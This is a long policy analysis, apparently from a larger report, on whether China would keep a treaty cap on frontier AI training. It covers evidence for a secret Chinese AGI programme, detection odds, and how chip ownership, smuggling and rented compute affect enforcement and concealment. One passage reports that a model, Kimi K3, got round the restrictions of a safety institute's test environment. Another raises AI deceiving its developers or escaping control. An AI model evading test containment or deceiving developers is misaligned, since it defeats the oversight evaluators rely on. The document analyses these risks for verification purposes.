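Economic growth helps keep the Party secure, since the Party has long justified its rule partly by making people richer. In late 2022, with the economy on its way to growing just 3.1% that year, among the worst results in decades, crowds protested against harsh Covid lockdowns and worsening economic conditions. ChatGPT appeared in the same weeks, and over the following months Beijing put growth first and softened its planned AI rules.

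Fear of falling behind the United States has the same effect. People familiar with the government's thinking told Woo that too much regulation could leave China second-tier in AI. China's bad experiences with technologically stronger foreigners go back to the Opium Wars, and many Party members would see a permanent American lead as a threat to the Party's rule.

America's lead appears to be shrinking for now, which makes stopping less attractive. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, writes that governments everywhere see AI as a way to gain a future strategic advantage in national defence as well as the economy. Zhou points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one set of independent tests, and concludes that the gap with America keeps narrowing.

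AI also helps the Party watch its own citizens and strengthen its armed forces. It could keep some of these uses under a cap. Facial recognition, which Chinese companies were selling around the world before ChatGPT existed, works with models far too small for a cap of 10²⁷ operations to affect. The Party would lose more in newer uses, such as reading and summarising the private messages of millions of people or planning military operations, if these kept improving with larger models. The army would also worry that American forces had secretly kept a better model.

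Chinese companies are not behaving as if they expect a cap. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters and more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to *前沿模型能力加速躍升* (2026), a round-up based on Xinhua's reporting. That much electricity could power 50 runs like the one in the earlier example at once. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea".

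Chinese AI labs may not expect the superintelligence that treaty campaigners fear. Jacquesthibs has the impression that many people in these labs now believe in human-level AI, but not yet in superintelligence. If the Party's leaders think the same way, they will see a powerful model mainly as a tool that somebody has to control, and the important decision will be who controls it.

### Limits for companies and a project for the state

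A Party that sees AI mainly as a source of power has reason to restrict private labs and build its own. A private company with the best AI could become a rival to the Party, and a foreign government with the best AI could become a much more dangerous one. Stopping AI development at Alibaba and DeepSeek would deal with the domestic rivals but leave China exposed to foreign ones, whereas moving the companies' best researchers and chips into a state project would address both threats.

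Beijing has done something like this with money. The central bank objected to digital money that it couldn't control, and in September 2021 it declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. At the time it was testing a digital currency of its own, which it could control.

Washington could see such a halt, but it would prove little. Chinese officials could truthfully call it strict enforcement, and whether China had kept its promise would depend on whether the agreement also covered the state. Claims that a state AGI project already exists need separate evidence, because a motive for one doesn't show that Beijing has started it.

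The Party would have reasons to hesitate over a state AI project. The person or organisation running it could become a danger to Xi. He has expelled several top generals from the Party since 2024, so he may be reluctant to give the army the country's most powerful technology. Taking over DeepSeek could also drive away the people who made it successful.

State ownership wouldn't protect the Party if the AI itself escaped control. A system could deceive its developers in a military laboratory as easily as in a private one in Hangzhou. Leaders who feared this would want to stop the state's own work, and would have a selfish reason to make sure it had stopped. The Party's fear for its own survival could therefore make a Chinese pledge very reliable if its leaders are more afraid of AI, or nearly worthless if they are more afraid of the people who might control it.

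### What would show that Beijing means it

Speeches and essays cannot settle this, because the Party gives up almost nothing by publishing them. A binding rule would be much better evidence if it limited dangerous abilities and companies lost money or time by obeying it. Regulators could require every large developer to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, hack or copy themselves, and block the release of any model that failed. They could also make companies register big training runs before starting them. Either rule would be more convincing if it also applied to state laboratories, since the Party would then be limiting its own power as well as that of private companies.

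No public Chinese rule does any of this. The binding tests for chatbots mostly cover political content. The 2026 rules on companion chatbots do take customers away from companies by banning AI partners for minors, but their purpose is to protect users' wellbeing. Chinese policies on loss of control are either voluntary or limited to calls for general improvements by developers.

Beijing might have stricter rules that it hasn't published, as it does for chip purchases. If so, outsiders could expect to see the effects, such as a leading Chinese model that, for no commercial reason, arrives late or lacks some of its abilities. There is no well-documented case of this so far.

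In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, the sort of behaviour the Chinese framework warns about. Moonshot had already published the complete model, so an order to withdraw it would have achieved little. Chinese regulators could still examine its successor before Moonshot lets anyone download it, and delay the release if it behaves the same way.

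## The evidence for a secret Chinese AGI programme

Regulators could delay Moonshot's next model because Moonshot releases its models in public. Some Americans suspect that the Chinese state is building AGI somewhere less visible, or that it would do so once an agreement gave it a reason to hide. Writers on the subject often run together three separate claims:

- China already has a secret AGI programme.
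- China is openly racing to build AGI.
- China would start a secret programme if it signed a limit.

A defector's testimony or an unexplained power line could support the claim that a secret programme exists. Speeches, budgets and published research could show that China is openly racing to build AGI, but they provide little evidence about any hidden work. Nobody can have direct evidence of what China would do after signing a limit, so people argue about it based on China's motives and past behaviour.

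### A military complex near Beijing

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes the most specific suggestion of a hidden site in a newsletter titled *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He starts from Financial Times reports about a military complex under construction south-west of Beijing. It covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and seems to have a large underground section.

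Webster argues that the site would suit an AGI data centre. The complex has room to keep all the chips together. A nearby lake could provide cooling water and partly mask the heat. Heavy security would not seem odd at a military headquarters.

All of this explains only why a data centre could be there. Webster admits that a review he calls preliminary and non-specialist found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the site. He adds that a government with a covert programme would try to hide the evidence, which is true but applies equally to every large guarded site in China.

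Military experts expect the complex to replace the army's existing command centre in Beijing's Western Hills, according to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center*. A wartime headquarters needs space, guards and bunkers too, so these features can't distinguish it from a data centre, but electricity use and heat might. The forbidden training run from the earlier example would use about 400 megawatts, nearly all of which would end up as heat. If that heat went into a lake of one square kilometre, the lake would have to shed more than twice as much energy as it gets from average Beijing sunshine. Satellites that measure surface temperature could probably detect the extra heat.

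Satellite pictures revealed the complex during construction, but they don't show what will go inside. American analysts had a similar problem in 1964. They had photographs of China's nuclear test site before its first test, but they expected a plutonium bomb and China exploded a uranium one.

### Forecasts of a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that is probably the most influential warning about China and AGI. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China is still in the race. He expects China's leaders to make an extraordinary effort once they understand what AGI could do, building data centres and power stations faster than America and stealing the American labs' methods.

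Aschenbrenner predicts a race but doesn't claim to have found a secret programme. His evidence mostly concerns what China could do. It builds power stations quickly, and it could steal from American labs, which guarded their secrets badly. If he is right about theft, though, a hidden project could skip many of the experiments that come before a big training run, so it would need fewer people and chips and be harder to notice.

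The AI 2027 scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, describes such a project. In the story, China's leader begins nationalising AI research in mid-2026. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, with a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power station. The project soon has almost half of China's AI computing power, and Chinese spies steal an American model. The project isn't very secret, since American officials know about it and draw up plans to attack Chinese data centres.

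A critic in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls the scenario "speculative science fiction". The scenario is a forecast written as a story, so it can't be evidence that the project exists. But readers can now compare its early steps with what has happened. Mid-2026 has passed with no public sign of nationalisation, and DeepSeek was raising money during that period on terms that left Liang Wenfeng in charge.

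### The call for an American Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

The commission published little to support him. Its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), documents heavy state investment in AI and mentions "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models. But a government can want advanced models without trying to build AGI. The commission also found that America led in models and total computing power.

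On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised it in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that America race to build it. He also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

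Lovely said the commission hadn't shown that China was racing, and was careful not to claim that it wasn't. When another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, described the proposed project to Axios (2025) a few months later, he said AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which is an impression of the whole industry rather than a finding about Beijing.

### What China does in the open

There is better evidence of an open race than the commission offered. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, makes the most thorough case in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), which traces the idea through Chinese policy documents. The national AI plan of 2017 included general AI among its research topics. In 2020, the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The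 city promised in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", and in August 2025 the central government's AI+ plan set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that the central government wants both AGI and the widespread use of AI, and sees each as helping the other.

The dispute is partly about translation. Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, points out that officials often use the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, to mean something closer to "general-purpose AI". Beijing's 2023 policy uses it to discuss ordinary support for chips, data and models. The AI+ plan is also weaker evidence than Johnson suggests, because its numerical targets for 2027 and 2030 are for how widely people use AI devices and agents. Sinolytics, a consultancy, finds that the central government has not formally made AGI a policy goal, although a Politburo meeting in April 2023 stressed its importance.

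Chinese company leaders are much clearer. Chan notes that many of them talk openly about pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The army is interested too, and its newspaper ran a full-page article on AGI and war in January 2025, according to *PLA Daily Translation* (2026).

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has the most detailed research on state-backed work. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two groups that aim at AGI and use Wuhan as a test bed. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation works with Huawei on large models that learn from use in industry. BIGAI and Peking University are building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people meant to help officials govern and help the AI learn. A follow-up, *China's Embodied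 AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), finds a nationwide move towards AI that learns through robots, vehicles and other machines.

Hannas and his co-authors conclude that the national government shares the companies' goal of AGI. But they learned about this work from the institutes' own websites, news releases and funding notices, so the work is not secret. The computing power they report is also modest. Wuhan's AI Computing Center had 400 petaflops in September 2024, which at face value matches about 400 H100s. It would need roughly 200 years to complete the example run. All the city's computing centres together, with a projected 30 exaflops, would need more than two and a half years.

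The institutes could still matter to a secret programme, because their staff already work for the state and some of them are trying methods that American labs neglect. If one of those methods needed far less computation, a search for enormous data centres would miss the programme. However, the social simulator and the robots depend on wide use in real cities and factories, which would be hard to hide.

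### Analysts who see no race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue the opposite in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). They found no signs of major investment in a Manhattan Project-style programme. They say most influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that Beijing mainly wants AI to make the economy more productive. Rinehart (2025), in *China’s AI Strategy*, also concludes that China prioritises adopting AI over developing AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who want AI throughout the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer.

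These analysts have a good case about government policy but a weaker one about China as a whole, since its leading labs say they want AGI. Their evidence is also getting old. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the American think tank CNAS, found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. That seems the fairest description of the public evidence.

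Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that China has no Manhattan-scale budget for AGI, it could still have a secret project big enough to break a limit. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American economic output. The same share of China's economy would be about $80 billion a year, which would be hard to hide. But the example run would cost about $1.4 billion in rented chips, under 2% of that. If the state used chips it already controlled, the extra spending could be smaller still.

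Both camps include people with a stake in the answer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the Chinese threat to argue for lighter regulation and military contracts. It draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his view of China.

### What American intelligence agencies have published

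American intelligence agencies should be better placed than think tanks to find a hidden programme. In their annual threat assessment for 2025, they warned that China was seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) repeated the warning in March, called China the most capable competitor in AI, and described it as "driving AI adoption at scale" with its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. The passage on China's AI does not mention AGI or a secret programme.

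In 2017, China published its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so the agencies were not revealing a hidden plan. Lovely points out that the 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which is a target for ordinary industrial growth and far below what AGI might be worth.

The agencies' silence about a secret programme is only mildly reassuring. They write these assessments for the public and give policymakers more information in classified briefings. If they had found a hidden data centre, they might keep quiet to protect their source.

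### The secret chip machine

The best precedent for a hidden Chinese AI programme is a secret project to build a chipmaking machine. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses light to print the tiny circuits of the most advanced chips. ASML, the only company that sells these machines, has never supplied one to China. The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

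Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who warned Davos about reckless competition, heads the Party commission that runs the chip strategy. Huawei, a private company, helped coordinate thousands of engineers at firms and state institutes across the country. They kept the project secret in several ways:

- Recruits who had worked for ASML received identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work.
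- Managers isolated Huawei's teams from each other, so that few employees knew how far the work extended.
- Staff on the chip teams often slept on site during the week, and those with the most sensitive tasks had limited use of their phones.
- Intermediary companies sometimes concealed who was buying the parts.

The project stayed secret for a long time. China began its drive to recruit foreign-based chip experts in 2019, and the team finished the prototype in early 2025. That April, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. The public learned of the prototype only in December, when two people with knowledge of the project spoke anonymously to Reuters.

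Some clues had been public. One former ASML scientist's team in Shanghai filed eight patents on the light source in 18 months, a state institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and Chinese auctions sold older ASML equipment. Outsiders could tell from these clues that China was working on the technology, but not that it had a prototype. Company and recruitment records can help once someone knows what to look for. In 2026 Reuters used them to connect two businesses in a separate effort to make less advanced lithography machines.

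The project shows that the Chinese state and a private company can hide the most important part of a very large undertaking for years. An AI project might be easier to hide in some ways. It could use Chinese researchers and chips already in the country, while the lithography team needed people and parts from foreign companies. Fewer people would also have to keep it secret. But a large training run would use far more electricity than one prototype.

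The lithography project is a limited precedent because China had never promised not to build the machine. It shows that China can keep secrets, not that it would break an agreement. American intelligence may also have known about the project before Reuters did. The public hears only about secret projects that somebody exposes, so the known cases make exposure look more likely than it is.

Even a leak as informative as this one would probably come too late to stop a training run. The story about the lithography machine appeared months after it was built, though the machine still needed years of work. A 100-day training run could be over, and its model in use, before anyone leaked it.

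### How much silence proves

Nobody has published credible evidence of a secret Chinese AGI programme. Whether that is reassuring depends on how likely outsiders were to notice one.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance that a secret programme exists at 20%, and thinks outsiders would have had a 50% chance of noticing it by now. In 100 such cases, 20 would have a programme, and outsiders would have noticed 10 of those. In the remaining 90 cases outsiders would have noticed nothing, but 10 would still have a programme. Seeing no sign of a programme therefore lowers the estimate from 20% to 10 in 90, or about 11%.

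If outsiders had only a 10% chance of noticing each programme, they would have found two of the 20. The other 18 would be among the 98 Chinas where they found nothing, so the estimate would still be about 18%.

If *p* is the starting estimate of the probability that a programme exists and *d* is the chance of noticing one that does, the estimate after no sighting is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). This assumes nobody raises a convincing false alarm. The inputs in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

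| Starting estimate | 10% chance of notice | 50% chance of notice | 90% chance of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

A secret programme is much more likely to be noticed if it uses a site with 290,000 chips than if it consists of a few dozen researchers on borrowed machines. But even a big programme might go unnoticed, since thousands of people worked on the lithography project and its prototype still stayed out of the news.

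By the same arithmetic, secrecy is no reason to raise the estimate. If Beijing could hide a programme perfectly, there would be no chance of anyone noticing it, and the lack of evidence would leave the estimate at 20%. Webster's point that China would conceal the evidence is a fair reason not to be reassured when none is found, but it doesn't make a data centre under Beijing Military City any more likely.

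If outsiders would be unlikely to notice a secret programme, seeing no sign of one barely changes their estimates of whether it exists. Someone who starts at 50% because the Party has strong motives will still be worried, and someone who starts at 5% because Beijing seems more interested in factories than in AGI will still be calm. Searching harder would do more to settle their disagreement than waiting longer with the same limited ability to detect a programme.

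### If China signed a limit

China currently has little reason to hide a large AI project. No agreement forbids one, and Chinese companies can train the biggest models their chips allow. Beijing might hide a project to protect smuggled chips or to guard against sabotage, but it can also let Alibaba and DeepSeek do the work.

A limit on AI would change China's incentives, because forbidden work would have to be secret and success could be worth more if American labs had slowed down. So even proof that China has no secret programme today would be weak evidence about what it would do after signing an agreement. McGuire and other sceptics expect China to cheat, but they don't point to any known preparations.

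Steve Hsu, an American physicist who has long been impressed by Chinese science, said after meeting investors, officials and researchers in 2024 that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project. According to a reader's summary of his account in Lovely's article, Hsu thought nobody would risk a billion dollars on one training run without clear support from the top, but that China was very good at large scientific projects once the government set a definite goal. If that is still true, the absence of a programme is mainly evidence that the government hasn't ordered one, and China could move quickly if it did.

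Washington could improve its chances of noticing a secret programme before it signed any agreement. Hannas and his co-authors think the United States and its allies lack a reliable way to follow China's AI progress. An earlier study, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, used published papers to locate Chinese work on general AI, but warned that this monitoring could not be kept up without a national programme to support it. CNAS also wants the US government to track the inputs to AGI.

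That work would be most useful if it began while Chinese researchers were still publishing and companies had no limit to evade. Analysts who already knew where the leading researchers worked and where the biggest clusters were would have a better chance of noticing if some of them disappeared after a limit took effect.

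## Whether state telecoms and national computing centres make compute easier to control or to hide

China's largest computing clusters have several kinds of owner. Three state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, rent out AI chips. Cities run their own computing centres, while Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu have private clouds. The central government is connecting many of these sites into a national network. Beijing could use the part it owns to deny chips to a disobedient lab or to host a secret project.

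### Who owns the chips

Chinese officials measure AI compute in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, roughly the peak output of 1,000 H100s. China had 2,185 EFLOPS by the official count at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, and the government aims to reach 9,800 by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

The telecoms companies publish their own totals. The first figure below comes from China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026), the second from China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) and the third from Caixin Global (2026). The December 2025 share is based on the national total of 1,590 EFLOPS in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

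| Company | AI compute | Date | Share of official national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 112.7 EFLOPS | June 2026 | 5.2% |
| China Telecom | more than 118.8 EFLOPS | June 2026 | 5.4% |
| China Unicom | 45 EFLOPS | December 2025 | 2.8% |

Together the three telecoms have about 13% of the total, though they may own less. China Mobile's figure includes compute it rents, and China Telecom's includes compute on other owners' machines that its platform can reach, so some chips could be counted twice.

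Under the "East Data, West Computing" plan, which began in 2022, the government steers data centres towards eight national hubs, which are locations rather than owners of compute. Several are in western regions with cheap land and electricity. One is around Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, a city with more than 125 EFLOPS of compute, 96% of it for AI, according to 廉 (2026). Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan a year to support the industry, including vouchers that help customers pay for compute. Some of the city's chips are in a China Mobile centre, so its total overlaps with the figures in the table. City-run centres, such as Wuhan's, can be far smaller.

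The private cloud companies don't regularly publish comparable totals, but their spending gives a rough idea of their size. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, an average of about 63 billion every six months. China Unicom spent about 9 billion yuan on computing in the first half of 2026. So the big internet companies probably have more of the compute that matters for advanced models than the state telecoms do.

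### China's share of the world's compute

Foreign researchers try to count the chips themselves. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese users have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Where the chips came from | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
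|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Data centres abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

China has access to roughly 14% of a world stock of about 20 million chips, but only about 9% of the stock is physically in China. Epoch AI has a higher estimate for smuggling, but its figures also imply that about 9% of the world's compute is in China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes an earlier Epoch estimate of 15% for China and 70% for the United States.

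A second ChinaTalk article calculated how many chips Chinese AI companies would need for the work they do. It also arrived at 2.8 million, though it acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Most of the uncertainty comes from rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. China's share would be about 12% at the lower figure and more than half at the higher one. The higher figure is an upper bound, not a likely value, but cloud providers have published nothing that rules it out.

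### What Beijing can order a state operator to do

The Party chooses the heads of the three telecoms companies. In 2015 it made the chairmen of China Telecom and China Unicom swap jobs, although the companies were competitors. An executive whose job the Party controls would be unlikely to defy an order to close a lab's account.

The state telecoms are also bringing their machines under central control. China Mobile has set up an Office of Computing Power and uses one scheduling system across its national, hub and regional platforms. China Telecom's Xirang platform can send work to more than 20 types of chip, and China Unicom has a similar system called Xingluo (China Unicom, 2026).

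The forbidden run from the earlier example would cost about 9.4 billion yuan, so head office would find it hard to overlook. China Mobile earned only 5.3 billion yuan from AI computing services in the first half of 2026. A small run would be easier to miss, and local sales teams have an incentive not to ask questions.

Two government systems are meant to give Beijing a wider view of the country's compute. The industry ministry's China Computing Platform now links the platforms of all 31 provinces, Xinhua reported in September 2026. Xinhua also acknowledged that China had lacked a clear count of its compute and that monitoring had been slow. The National Data Administration, under the state planning agency, has a separate trial platform that monitored 1,450 EFLOPS in August, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the June national total, so much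 of the country's compute was still outside the platform.

Both systems seem to be for counting machines and finding spare capacity. Enforcing a cap would require a more detailed record of which customer is using which chips and for how long.

Beijing already tells some data centres which chips to buy. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials could also require each centre to register every large training run as a condition of that funding.

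### How to cut off a lab

Suppose officials discovered that a lab was 20 days into the forbidden run. They could act in this order:

1. They ask the lab, the cloud companies and the operators of the national platforms where the lab's chips are.
2. They order the state telecoms to suspend the lab's jobs and freeze its stored files.
3. They tell Alibaba, Tencent and other private clouds to do the same. These companies need telecoms licences from the industry ministry, so refusing would be risky.
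4. If the lab has its own data centre, they order the electricity company to disconnect it, as officials in Sichuan did to Bitcoin miners in 2021.
5. If the lab rents chips abroad, they order its managers to stop the work and try to block payments to the foreign provider.

Officials would have to take steps two to five at almost the same time, because a lab that lost one cluster could continue training on another. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, and the lab could resume from the latest one.

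State ownership of chips would matter most if a lab rented them from China Mobile or China Telecom. To enforce limits on Alibaba or ByteDance, which have their own clouds, Beijing would depend on regulators and the electricity supply. The state owns the main grid companies, so it can cut power to almost any large data centre in China, whoever owns the chips, but it cannot do the same to data centres in Malaysia.

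### How a state operator could hide a run

A telecoms company such as China Mobile buys chips in bulk and divides them among thousands of customers, so its suppliers know that it bought the chips but not who is using them. The company keeps the job records and would have to classify them if ordered to. Telecoms companies also include rented and borrowed capacity in their published totals, so a foreign analyst couldn't expect those totals to match their purchases, even if the companies reported them honestly.

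Machines reported as idle could also hide a training run. Chinese media reported in 2025 that up to 80% of newly built AI computing capacity was unused, because investors had rushed to build centres without knowing who would need them. In mid-2026, computing facilities nationwide were 71.4% utilised, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). If that rate applied to AI chips, about 625 of the 2,185 EFLOPS would be unused, more than twice what the example run needs. But the utilisation rate covers computing facilities in general, and the unused chips would come from different makers and be spread across many sites.

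The telecoms companies' own figures suggest they have less spare capacity. China Mobile says more than 90% of its AI compute in service is being used. The rest would take about seven years to complete the example run. China Unicom uses about three-quarters of its 1.15 million standard cabinets. The empty ones could in theory supply nearly 750 megawatts, which is enough for the run, but someone would still have to provide the chips.

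Military and civilian work can share a site too. In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin because it believed scientists were using the centres' machines for nuclear weapons research. The centres also served universities and companies, so an inspector who found chips there would have learned little about what the chips were used for.

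The state could therefore hide a project inside its telecoms companies, but there is no public case of it doing so with a large AI model.

### What outsiders could still trace

State ownership makes purchases of compute easier to trace, because state companies usually buy expensive equipment through public tenders. MLex used the national procurement portal to trace a China Mobile purchase of AI equipment in 2025–26, which included servers built around Huawei's Ascend chips. Three of Huawei's partners won the bidding. ByteDance, a private company, has no duty to publish similar records. But Chinese tendering law exempts purchases that involve state secrets, so tenders are most useful for learning how much compute the state has for ordinary work. If a cluster known from a tender stopped serving customers, analysts could ask where it had gone.

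Outsiders can learn about private labs from their job advertisements. Epoch AI examined more than 1,600 from six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and found that the labs still relied on Nvidia chips while exploring Chinese ones. A state operator could staff a secret project without advertising, using engineers it already employed. Some of them might stop publishing or appearing at conferences, but fewer people would notice because telecoms engineers are less famous than DeepSeek's researchers.

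Satellites can find a new data centre by its cooling equipment and electricity substation, but they are much worse at showing that an existing one has a new user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch's map of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's compute. China Unicom has finished seven AI data-centre parks of 100 megawatts each. The example run would fill four of them and displace many customers. China Mobile is building parks of a gigawatt or more. The same run would take up less than half of one and might look like ordinary business.

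Electricity records would help Beijing more than foreigners, since the state grid companies hold them. But the government wants more data centres to take power directly from wind and solar plants, and power that doesn't pass through the public grid may not appear in those records. Economic Information Daily, a newspaper run by Xinhua, describes one such project near Beijing worth 26.2 billion yuan. Missing records would remove a check on city leaders like the one who disguised a Bitcoin mine in Fuzhou.

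### Smuggled chips

Sales records used to be the most dependable way to track Chinese compute, because nearly all the best chips came from American companies. Smuggling has made those records incomplete. Public allegations of diverted or missing chips add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Its higher estimate of 660,000 rests partly on a guess that journalists and investigators have found only about a quarter of the diverted chips.

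In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China. When Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, most of the allegations it counted were still unproven in court. A smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, led to a plea deal covering 1,776 chips believed to have reached China.

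Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That shortfall is the evidence against the company, though the other 50,000 may not all have gone to China. The servers in Singapore's fraud case against three men were worth $390 million, according to CNAS (2025).

Customs figures support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain by the usual differences in how countries record the same trade.

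Selling smuggled Nvidia chips is legal inside China, so Beijing could register them without admitting that anyone had broken Chinese law. It may already know about some that Washington has lost track of. But a large cluster of smuggled chips would be harder to run because Nvidia wouldn't service it.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies have less need to smuggle chips if they can rent them. The biggest known example is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance. Renting was generally legal under American rules in April 2026. According to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, the Commerce Department on 31 May extended its licensing rules to buyers with Chinese parent companies. The rules evidently still had gaps, since the department was trying to tighten the rules on rented chips again in November.

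ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. A reader replied that the delay shouldn't matter much. This seems right, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with each other, but not with engineers in Beijing. The reader thought China's limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

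Beijing is usually better placed than Washington to enforce a pledge to limit AI, but the reverse is true when Chinese labs rent chips abroad. Beijing cannot disconnect a data centre in Johor, but Washington could require Oracle to report who its customers are and how much compute they use. So far Washington has little of this information. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. A rule requiring them to tell the US government would provide more of the missing information than any promise from Beijing.

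### Chips that never cross a border

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies designed and sold about half of the compute now in China, or 904,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei accounts for roughly 700,000 of these. No American company sold these chips, so none has a list of the customers who bought them.

A foreign chip supplier can learn a lot about its customers. When a broker arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia sent staff to check that the customer had installed them properly because the order was so large. Huawei's engineers also visit customers, but Chinese secrecy law would stop them from telling foreigners about a classified site. Plan A's tracing estimate relies heavily on foreign companies' sales records, so it becomes harder to meet as China replaces those companies' products.

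Some chips may never be sold. When Alibaba puts chips from its own unit, T-Head, in its own data centres, the designer, buyer and user all belong to the same group. T-Head has supplied an estimated 470,000 chips, and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 200,000.

Outsiders can still estimate how many chips China makes. Several smaller Chinese chip companies have sold shares or plan to, and their prospectuses report sales, though Huawei is privately owned and publishes much less. Analysts can also estimate output from component shortages. Wing says a shortage of Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, will limit Huawei to between 250,000 and 300,000 910C-class chips in 2026. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, that equals at most 230,000 H100s, fewer than the example run needs.

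That kind of estimate limits how big a secret project could be but doesn't show where the chips went. Beijing could track them by ordering Huawei and its manufacturers to give every chip a serial number and report each delivery. The switch to Chinese chips would therefore make limits easier for Beijing to enforce but harder for foreign inspectors to verify, because they would need to see those delivery records too.

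### A large run and a small one

A run on 290,000 H100s would strain the state telecoms today. If all three companies used every chip in their published totals, the run would take about 105 days. Their customers would lose service, and the run would have to use many types of chips across many sites. A run using only Huawei's 910C would need about 378,000 chips, more than half the number Huawei has supplied, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

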